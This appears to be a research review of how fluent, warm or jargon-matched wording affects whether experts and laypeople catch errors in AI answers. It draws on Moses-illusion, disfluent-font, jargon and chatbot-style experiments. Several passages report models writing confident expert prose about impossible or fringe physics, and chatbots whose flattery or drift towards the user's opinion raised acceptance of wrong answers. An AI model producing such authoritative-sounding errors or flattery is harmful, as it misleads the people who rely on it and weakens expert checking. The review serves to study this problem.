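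Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked an error were more likely to give it as an answer to a later question, even if they had known the correct fact beforehand. Cantor and Marsh found that experts did this less often in their own field. Because missing an error can change later answers, a knowledge test given after the flawed questions will wrongly class some people as never having known the fact. Researchers commonly exclude these people's answers, which makes the illusion look smaller than it is.

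### Ease of reading

The idea that register matching makes experts less careful rests partly on processing fluency, which is how easily people take in information. Song and Schwarz explain why this ease can make a claim seem familiar and true. Familiar material is easier to process, so people can mistake the ease of reading clear print for familiarity. They may then think the claim is true because other people probably believe a claim they seem to have heard before.

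In one experiment, people more often judged statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" to be true when the colour of the print made them easy to read. In another, people more readily accepted "woes unite foes" than "woes unite enemies", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. People also tend to scrutinise familiar messages less carefully. Fluency could therefore lead readers to miss errors, either because a claim seems truer or because they check it less.

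Song and Schwarz tested whether a hard-to-read font changes the Moses illusion by giving 32 undergraduates two questions, either in black Arial or in a grey script font. The share who answered "two" to the Moses question was 88% with the easy font and 53% with the hard one. A second experiment asked 60 undergraduates what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story (it was Jonah who was swallowed), and the share who answered "whale" or "fish" fell from 47% with the easy font to 23% with the hard one.

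Fewer people correctly answered the other question, which had no error, when it was in the hard font. It asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% answered Switzerland with the easy font and 53% with the hard font. The drop in the second experiment, from 63% to 50%, was smaller and could be chance. Nobody called this question flawed, so strictly speaking there were no false alarms, but people seem to have become less willing to trust their first thought, whether it was right or wrong. An expert who reacted the same way to awkward text would catch more errors but also spend more time doubting correct answers.

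The evidence has mostly gone against the broader claim that hard-to-read fonts make people think more carefully. The claim became famous through an experiment in which 40 people tried to solve three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People seemed to solve more of the problems when the font was hard to read.

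Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found no effect. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy-to-read fonts and 1.42 with hard-to-read ones, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read fonts but did not reason better. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, reached the same conclusion for a wider range of problems.

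This doesn't refute Song and Schwarz's result, because the tasks differ. The bat-and-ball problem requires a person to work out a new answer, and slowing down doesn't help someone who can't do that. A person can catch the Moses error just by remembering something they already know, which is closer to what an expert does when checking an AI's answer.

*Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the University of California, San Diego, directly replicated the first experiment online. Of the participants who knew that the Ark was Noah's, 92% (23 of 25) answered "two" with the easy font and 69% (18 of 26) with the hard one. The project reports a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.075.

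The results of all three experiments point in the same direction, but together the experiments included fewer than 150 people, each of whom answered only one flawed question. Font may affect the Moses illusion, but the evidence is weak, and the failure of the broader claim is a reason for caution.

The effect, if real, may disappear once readers know its cause. Song and Schwarz expect a hard font to stop mattering when people's attention is drawn to it, because they then attribute the difficulty to the font rather than to the claim. Similarly, experts who know that a chatbot writes fluently in every field might learn to discount how smoothly its answers read. But people may not be able to do this when text reads easily, because there is no difficulty to notice.

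### When errors are rare

Bottoms and colleagues also varied how many of the questions were flawed. People still overlooked many errors, but they were better at catching them when errors were more common. Speckmann and Unkelbach told their students to expect some flawed questions, and half of the questions were flawed. A professional reading a good model's answers will encounter errors much less often, and so may miss a larger share of them than people did in these experiments.

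Part of this decline is reasonable, since the best threshold for objecting rises as errors become rarer. The table shows how the hit rate that minimizes total harm would fall as a result for the invented expert in the earlier worked example, whose d′ with plain text was 1.81. It first assumes that a missed error is as bad as a needless flag, then that it is four times as bad.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Best hit rate, equal harm | Best hit rate, missed error four times as bad |
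|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 82% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% |
| 1 | 5% | 19% |

With equal harm, the expert misses about nine errors per 100 answers when 20 are wrong, about four when five are wrong, and about one when one is wrong. As the model improves, fewer errors get through, but she catches a smaller share of the errors it still makes, and almost none when only one answer in 100 is wrong.

It is uncertain whether real readers behave this way, because Bottoms and colleagues' participants could have caught more errors either by lowering their threshold or by reading more closely. The result does suggest one way register could matter. If an answer in fluent clinical language leads a cardiologist to assume that the model rarely makes mistakes, she may check it as she would a reliable colleague's work.

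### Quick doubts

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested whether readers catch errors only when they stop to think, as the partial-match account can seem to imply. They asked people to answer each question twice. People gave the first answer under time pressure while also doing another task that occupied their attention. They could then take as long as they liked over the second answer. Half of the 20 questions were flawed, such as one about who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball.

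Some people who avoided the illusion spotted the error in their rushed first answer, without needing time to think. Even when rushed, people who missed the error were less confident than they were about questions without an error, so a reader can sense that something is wrong without identifying the error or acting on the doubt. Both early detection and the drop in confidence tended to depend on how closely the wrong word was related to the right one.

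Thinking time still matters, since earlier experiments cited by Beucler and colleagues found that people missed more errors when they were occupied by a second task. But the findings on confidence suggest that a simple safeguard would be to ask experts how sure they are about each answer, as well as whether they approve it, and to recheck the answers they approve with less confidence than usual. This has not been tested with experts reading AI output. It would also fail if fluent text removed experts' doubt, and Beucler and colleagues did not vary fluency, so their results don't show whether it does.

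### From fonts to register

Each error in these experiments is a single wrong word in a short question, usually about general knowledge. An AI's answer to a professional may be several paragraphs long, and its error may be an omitted warning or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. A theory about matching words with memory applies less well to such errors, because no single word is wrong.

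Changing the font also differs from changing the register, because it leaves the words the same. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect ease of processing, including contrast, handwriting, print fonts and how familiar a speaker's accent is. A familiar accent is probably the closest of these to a familiar register, but it doesn't change the words either.

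Changing a text's register may affect both how easily a reader reads an error and how closely the error matches what she remembers. These effects could work against each other. A cardiologist may read "apixaban" more easily than "another blood thinner" and still be more likely to notice if the drug is wrong, because the precise term is less likely to partly match what she remembers.

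## Specialist vocabulary as a sign of competence

Wording can also influence what readers think of an author. People usually learn a profession's vocabulary along with its knowledge, so someone who uses the terms well probably knows the subject. An expert who judges an AI's answer this way may trust it as she would a colleague's and check it less.

Much of the evidence on this comes from laypeople. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first three, each person read three explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why crushed candy gives off light. One was plain, one had added jargon, and one had jargon in place of some of the plain words.

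The three experiments differed in how much their texts explained. A circular explanation of why scented candles might cause bladder cancer stated only that they change how bladder cells replicate. The version with jargon specified that they change "base excision repair", a way cells mend their DNA. Minimal explanations gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones gave every main step. The table shows how adding jargon to the plain text changed people's ratings on seven-point scales. Changes marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

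| Type of explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, even though it usually made texts harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople can tell when a circular explanation without jargon has a gap, but assume that a technical term fills it. In later experiments, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Replacing real terms with made-up ones, such as "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis", had the same effect, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms themselves.

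Jargon also made people think the source was more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. This can't be the main reason jargon raised satisfaction, because satisfaction rose only with circular explanations. But it supports part of the concern about register matching, at least for laypeople, who infer competence from vocabulary even when they don't find the text more satisfying.

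The effect shrank after people tried to write their own explanations. Their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. In several of the experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. That precaution makes sense for a layperson, but a cardiologist reading about heart valves is the expert others would ask.

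### Readers who know the terms

People who understand a term should be less likely to assume it fills a gap in an explanation. A specialist in DNA repair can see that naming base excision repair doesn't explain how a candle affects that process. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers might react differently, but did not test this.

Two earlier studies compared readers by training. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others circular, and each came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated what readers already knew about the finding. For instance, telling readers that a memory task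 activates brain areas involved in memory adds nothing to the explanation.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* describes three experiments, the first of which tested 81 novices. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience. Neuroscience experts found them no more satisfying, and sometimes less so. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins in which the added neuroscience impressed non-experts most when the explanation was bad, while experts thought it made good explanations worse.

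In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's degrees, to rate the research in two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence presenting an equation for "sequential effects" to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in either abstract.

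People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher out of 100 than the one without it. People with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, which could be chance. General experience of reading research did not reduce the equation's effect, which was at least as large among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

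Scientists' training seems to have stopped them from being impressed by the equation, but it isn't clear that many of them noticed it was meaningless. A reader who noticed would have had good reason to mark the abstract down, but the scientists' average is compatible with anything from a penalty of about six points to a bonus of about three. They may have spotted the problem and thought it trivial, or they may have skipped the equation.

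Only 16 people had medical degrees, and their average gap of 3.0 points is too uncertain to show whether doctors are immune. Eriksson also notes that something other than mathematical training might explain the differences between fields.

In both studies, the technical material was padding, which readers could recognise as irrelevant if they understood it. When an AI matches an expert's register, the terms it uses are usually relevant. "Apixaban" and "thromboembolic protection" belong in an answer about anticoagulants even when the recommendation is wrong. Knowing the vocabulary therefore protects experts more clearly from empty jargon than from false statements that use the right terms.

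### A sociologist among physicists

Experts can mistake an outsider for a colleague. In 1972, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly all their conferences. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could discuss the physics with them.

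Collins defines interactional expertise as a command of a specialist field's language that comes from long conversation with specialists, without the ability to do their work, which he calls contributory expertise. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) argues that interactional expertise allows people to make sound technical judgements. For example, managers of large scientific projects must choose between technologies they don't build, and peer reviewers often judge methods they have never used.

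Collins tested himself with an imitation game, based on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, lists three of them:

- Is a spherical detector equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky?
- After a burst of waves has passed, does a bar-shaped detector keep ringing, and do the mirrors of an interferometer keep swinging? (An interferometer detects waves by comparing laser light from two long arms.)
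- If the end mirrors of an interferometer had opposite electric charges, could a radio wave have the same effect as a gravitational wave?

In *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins told Scientific American that he had never seen the questions before and had to work out the answers. The rules barred mathematical questions.

Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist, knowing that the other person was Collins. At most one of them succeeded, though accounts of the result differ. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) reports that seven couldn't tell and two chose Collins, while Rivelles reports that seven chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one was undecided. Collins took part in the test and gives the same figures twice, so his version is probably right.

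In Collins's test, the physicists had to decide who wrote the answers. His own answers were largely right, so the test doesn't show that the physicists missed errors. He insists that the exercise demonstrated real understanding and was not a hoax.

An anonymous forum user who attended one of Collins's talks recalls in *Faking It* that some of his answers were slightly wrong. In this account, one question was whether an interferometer could measure a distortion that affected both arms equally. Collins answered no, because the light from the two arms would still match. The physicist answered yes, because in principle one could time the light in a single arm. The judges expected a "no" and marked the physicist wrong. This is only one person's memory of a talk, but if it is accurate, experts rejected a defensible answer because they didn't expect it, which would count as a false alarm in an error-detection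 test.

*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that a mathematical problem would have exposed Collins at once. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The ban on mathematics therefore removed one of the best ways to tell a fluent speaker from a practitioner.

Collins later tried a harder test, because he had spent less time with the physicists and suspected that his expertise was fading. It had eight questions, such as what kinds of noise a detector avoids if it is underground and very cold, and how ten times more laser power would affect its sensitivity. This time, several people answered. The judges saw the answers in random order and marked each from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), for a maximum total of 32.

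| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists clearly distinguished the astronomers from people in their own field, so sounding like a scientist was not enough to impress them. The astronomer who did best had learned a good deal from seminars and papers. The social scientists who acted as judges gave everyone similar marks. The specialists rated Collins close to the physicists, but he knew most of the answers, so they may have been rewarding his knowledge as much as his vocabulary.

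One of Collins's mistakes was to think that underground detectors mainly avoid the gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. That was the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground matter more. When he marked the physicists' answers, he at first thought they were wrong. A language model that learned from older papers could repeat an outdated view just as fluently, and an expert who had not kept up would have trouble noticing.

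Collins also describes how physicists use what they know about an author to judge a paper. Joe Weber had lost much of his credibility by claiming to have detected gravitational waves, and in 1996 he published a paper claiming new support for those results. The paper looked respectable, and nearly 20 years later it still passed the automated screening of a physics preprint server. But when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. An expert can't judge a chatbot's answer this way unless she knows how often the chatbot is right about that kind of question.

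### When vocabulary is evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much weight good vocabulary deserves. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the answer is right ÷ probability of the evidence if it is wrong)

As an invented example, suppose that four out of five answers from junior colleagues are right, and that 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones use professional language well. Right answers are therefore three times as likely as wrong ones to use it well. When an answer does, the odds that it is right rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or from 80% to about 92% in probability.

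Now suppose that a model is also right four times out of five, but uses specialist vocabulary well in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. Dividing 98 by 95 gives about 1.03, so the odds that an answer is right rise only from 4:1 to about 4.1:1, and the probability stays at about 80%. If the model were right 99% of the time, an expert would have good reason to trust it, but its vocabulary would still add almost nothing to that reason.

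Clumsy idiom would be more informative, cutting the odds to about 0.6 to 1 for a colleague and 1.6 to 1 for the model. But the model would use it in fewer than 3% of its answers, so an expert would rarely get this warning.

An expert who judges the model as she would a colleague will therefore be too slow to object. The invented expert in the earlier worked example reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, with a d′ of 1.81, and a missed error is four times as bad for her as a needless flag. If she correctly sets the odds that an answer is right at 4.1 to 1, she catches about 81% of the errors at her best threshold. If she thinks the odds are 12 to 1, she chooses a threshold that catches about 62%, and misses about eight errors instead of four. She also flags only about 5 correct answers instead of 14, but the total harm rises from about 29 units to 36. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong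 ones hasn't changed, so correcting her beliefs about the model's vocabulary should be enough to fix the problem.

Some models will write expert prose about things that can't be true, though it is uncertain how often current models do this. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models to write up an impossible discovery for a physics journal, in which a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun spiralled into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models flagged that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns. None flagged that LIGO, the detector in the story, couldn't have observed such a system.

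In their main experiment, the researchers gave customised versions of GPT-5.1 ten fringe physics papers on each of two topics and told the models to treat the papers as authoritative. The answers were fluent and detailed, but two physicists gave them marks close to zero out of ten for correctness. So expert language does not always stop experts from recognising a bad answer. However, the physicists had chosen the papers and the questions, so they knew what to expect. The errors were also glaring, such as the statement that gravitational waves are not ripples in spacetime. An expert who isn't expecting a mistake may find a wrong drug name much harder to catch.

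### Terms without substance

Vocabulary would be a better guide to competence if models used specialist terms well only when they understood them. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested models' understanding of such terms with 4,618 definitions from an international standard. They made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words, then asked models whether each definition was correct. In the table, a hit is a rejected false definition and a false alarm is a rejected correct one, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

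| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 96.1% | 66.8% | 1.33 | −1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 62.2% | 1.28 | −0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.0% | 25.4% | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 89.6% | 67.1% | 0.82 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 96.2% | 83.7% | 0.79 | −1.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 77.8% | 0.65 | −1.09 |

Most of the models caught nearly all the false definitions, but only because they rejected most of the correct ones too. Opus 4.6 accepted far more of both. None was good at telling correct definitions from false ones, although they can all write fluently about software. Newer models may do better. The test may also have been too strict, since some shortened definitions would pass in ordinary use. Judging a definition is also different from using the term correctly in an answer.

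The errors the models missed suggest one way expertise might make errors harder to catch. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay off until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted those last words, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the result. Its explanation included the missing idea without noting that the definition had left it out. Human experts might do the same. Laypeople assume that a technical term fills a gap, while an expert who knows what is missing may supply it herself without noticing. A cardiologist could read "start apixaban" and assume that someone had already checked the patient's kidney function.

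Some experts react against technical wording. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise three abstracts for each of several research papers: the authors' original, the original edited by a language model, and one written entirely by the model. A common complaint about the model's own abstracts was that technical vocabulary hid a lack of concrete content. The researchers labelled this "empty technicality" and counted it 22 times. Some mathematicians make similar remarks about AI-written proofs.

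Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. One thought an abstract by the model was by "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Readers asked to guess each abstract's source were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance, and recognised only 3 of the 33 that the model had written alone. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so current models' prose may be less empty.

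Half of the readers knew how each abstract had been written. They tended to comment on whether the abstract gave evidence and figures, while those who had to guess looked more for stylistic clues to its origin. Labelling AI text might therefore direct experts' attention towards its content. But the guessing task gave the other readers a reason to study style. Akpinar and colleagues also did not plant errors, so it is unknown whether the informed readers would have caught more errors.

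## Experiments that change an AI's style while its answers stay the same

Researchers can test whether style affects how often people accept errors by showing them the same answers, right and wrong, in different styles. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did this in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) with a warm chatbot and a neutral one. People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. They probably also agreed with it more when it was right, so warmth may have made them more willing to accept any answer.

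Most participants in this and similar experiments were not experts on the questions, so the results show how style affects readers who can't easily check an answer from memory. Experts, such as a cardiologist reading about heart valves, may react differently.

### Warm and neutral answers

Yazan and colleagues recruited 199 people online to answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each person three correct and three wrong answers. One question asked which single man-eating animal is responsible for the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads deadly diseases but doesn't eat people. As in the Moses illusion, the wrong answer fits most of the question.

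To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. The warm versions had emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further. These additions presumably made the answers longer, which could itself have an effect. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the researchers did not set the chatbot's replies to these in advance, but about 60% of participants asked none.

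Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Someone who would accept a neutral wrong answer half the time would accept a warm one about two-thirds of the time. For correct answers, warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.9 (p = 0.057).

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, because only that one was statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same, differing by much less than the uncertainty in either. This looks like the "slower to object" case in the earlier worked example, where the criterion rises and sensitivity hardly changes.

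The evidence for any effect is modest. The researchers predicted in advance that warmth would increase agreement, but it had a significant effect in only one of the nine statistical models that included it. The models also adjusted for participants' ratings of how hard each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the answer, so if warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment would have hidden part of warmth's effect.

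When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly change how many people chose the correct option. This is compatible with the effect on agreement because, with four options, people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Agreement is the more relevant measure for an expert who checks an AI's work, because she can stop an error by objecting to it even if she doesn't yet know the right answer.

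In this experiment, the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether people opened other websites or questioned the chatbot further, though the estimates were imprecise. Personal habits mattered much more, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influenced people when the chatbot and other sources disagreed. If so, style could lead people to accept more errors even if they check just as often, whereas the worry about register matching is based on the assumption that experts miss more errors because they check less.

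People who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. But average familiarity was only about 2 on a seven-point scale, so the comparison is mostly between people who knew nothing and people who knew a little. In Cantor and Marsh's study, the biologists and historians had advanced training, and they caught more errors in their own fields.

### Explanations, sources and length

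In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) kept each answer the same but changed what came with it. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers appeared alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both.

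The explanations added evidence, so the experiment changed more than style. The researchers produced them by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so every explanation supported its answer. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the rates of agreement, counting disagreement with a wrong answer as a hit and disagreement with a correct answer as a false alarm.

| What Theta gave | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
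|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people's own guesses tended to agree with Theta's wrong answers.

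Explanations mainly made people more reluctant to object, raising c by about 0.25 with or without sources, and had little consistent effect on d′. Sources mainly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 24% when they had links but ignored them. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a chatbot cites.

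Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have been easier. Even so, people usually accepted answers they could have refuted with simple arithmetic or by rereading the paragraph.

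An expert might benefit more from an explanation, because each additional claim is another chance to notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to use explanations this way, but researchers have tested the idea with radiologists.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at judging which answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Depending on the model, long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34.

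People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. To measure how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. The long explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and the difference between the two scores could easily be chance.

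Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer the same, but the models wrote a separate explanation for each length, so the long ones contained more reasoning as well as more words. The participants also had little relevant knowledge. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Expressions of certainty strongly affected people's confidence. A model's internal probabilities, which scored about 0.75 to 0.78, distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones much better than people did. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match these probabilities, so that "I am not sure" went with low-probability answers. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

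Long answers also take more effort to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat in three rounds. Gemini answered one question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words and Le Chat in 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better. The last round included questions about things that don't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy, and cited credible sources that discussed related topics but not the summit.

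Oliveira and colleagues report that as tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. They also confused different qualities, such as correctness and relevance. But the study can't show that good writing caused the missed errors, because it did not include the same errors in worse prose. The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and both the questions and the evaluation forms changed between rounds, so the decline in the evaluators' judgment might have other causes. The study is better evidence of how people can miss plausible errors than of how often they do.

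### Matching the user's style

In the experiments above, everyone in a given condition saw the same style. Other researchers have built systems that adapt to each user, which is closer to register matching, but they have mostly measured what people thought of the system.

In an early example, *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019), Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues built a voice assistant that generated ten possible replies and favoured those closest to the user's own speech in length, repetition and use of pronouns. It also followed changes in the user's pace, pitch and loudness. The possible replies usually had similar meanings, but their content varied slightly. Thirty people talked to the assistant for about 18 minutes about topics such as films and a trip to London. Half of the people used a version with style matching and half used one without it.

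Matching did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the assistant (p = 0.22). It seemed to help among people with a "high consideration" style, who pause more and speak less forcefully. They rated the matching assistant 4.56 for trustworthiness and the non-matching one 3.6. But this compares nine people with five, and the evidence that the effect depended on conversational style was weak (p = 0.079).

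Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, found that adapting a chatbot's style to the user can backfire. They had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot, which is designed for social conversation. One version was always friendly and moderately formal. In the other, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and used the results to give the chatbot a style instruction, such as to be casual and social. The conversations were open-ended, so the researchers did not hold content fixed.

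People were less satisfied with the adaptive version and even rated it less adaptive than the fixed version (3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.14). Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes of style made the adaptive version seem less coherent. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

The adaptive version did not match its users' style more closely on average, although its match declined less during the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that one method of adapting worked badly, but provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot does match its users more closely. Specialists may also have a different experience, because a model that matched a cardiologist who always writes in clinical language would keep a fairly constant style.

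*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, and was either full of praise or neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when the chatbot also praised the user. Sun and Wang suggest that the combination made the chatbot seem less authentic.

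Professional language is usually neutral in tone, so an expert might be less suspicious of a model that adopts her mistaken view in clinical prose than of one that flatters her. However, Sun and Wang changed what the chatbot argued as well as how it sounded, and a view on self-driving cars is harder to judge right or wrong than a drug recommendation.

### Trust ratings and missed errors

Kim and colleagues' results show why it is unsafe to assume that people will miss more of a chatbot's errors if matching makes them trust it more. Participants rated on seven-point scales how well Theta justified each answer and how confident they were in their own final answer. The table shows the results for wrong answers only.

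| What came with the wrong answer | Quality of justification | Confidence | Agreed with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.81 | 4.92 | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 5.51 | 5.47 | 82.8% |
| Sources | 3.90 | 5.43 | 68.2% |

Explanations and sources both raised the ratings, and they raised confidence by almost the same amount. But people accepted more errors with explanations and fewer with sources, which no one could have predicted from the ratings alone.

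Ratings also barely differed between right and wrong answers. With an explanation but no sources, people rated the justification at 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which also used a model called Theta, found that people were slightly more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong (5.10) than when it was right (4.82). They also spent less time on the questions Theta got wrong. People's intuitions may have been wrong on those questions, but that is also when an expert most needs a warning.

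Yazan and colleagues measured how much people trusted chatbots in general. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer and about 1.7 times the odds of agreeing with a correct one. In signal detection terms, trust was mainly associated with a higher criterion. People reported their trust after the task, so their experience with the chatbot may also have influenced it.

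Being slower to object isn't always harmful, so researchers who want to judge a style need to record what people do with wrong answers separately from what they do with correct ones. Neither Hoegen and colleagues nor Brandt and Wang could do this, because small talk contains few claims for people to get wrong.

### Technical and plain wording

To test register directly, researchers would give people the same wrong answer in technical and plain language and count how many accept each version. Yun and colleagues compared technical and plain wording in questions put to models, not in answers read by people.

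In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), people with research experience used a chat interface that offered answers at different levels of complexity. Interviewers then asked them whether the complexity was appropriate or overwhelming and what they would change about the text. Interviews can show which answers people find useful, but people can't report errors they didn't notice.

The more complex answers differed in length and amount of information as well as jargon, so even if people had accepted more errors at one level of complexity, it would be unclear which difference was responsible. Yazan and colleagues' method of rewriting finished answers would largely avoid this problem, as long as the technical and plain versions contained the same claims. That is harder when changing register than when changing warmth, because technical terms tend to have narrower meanings than everyday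 ones.

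## Physicians given wrong AI output: mammogram ratings and drafted messages

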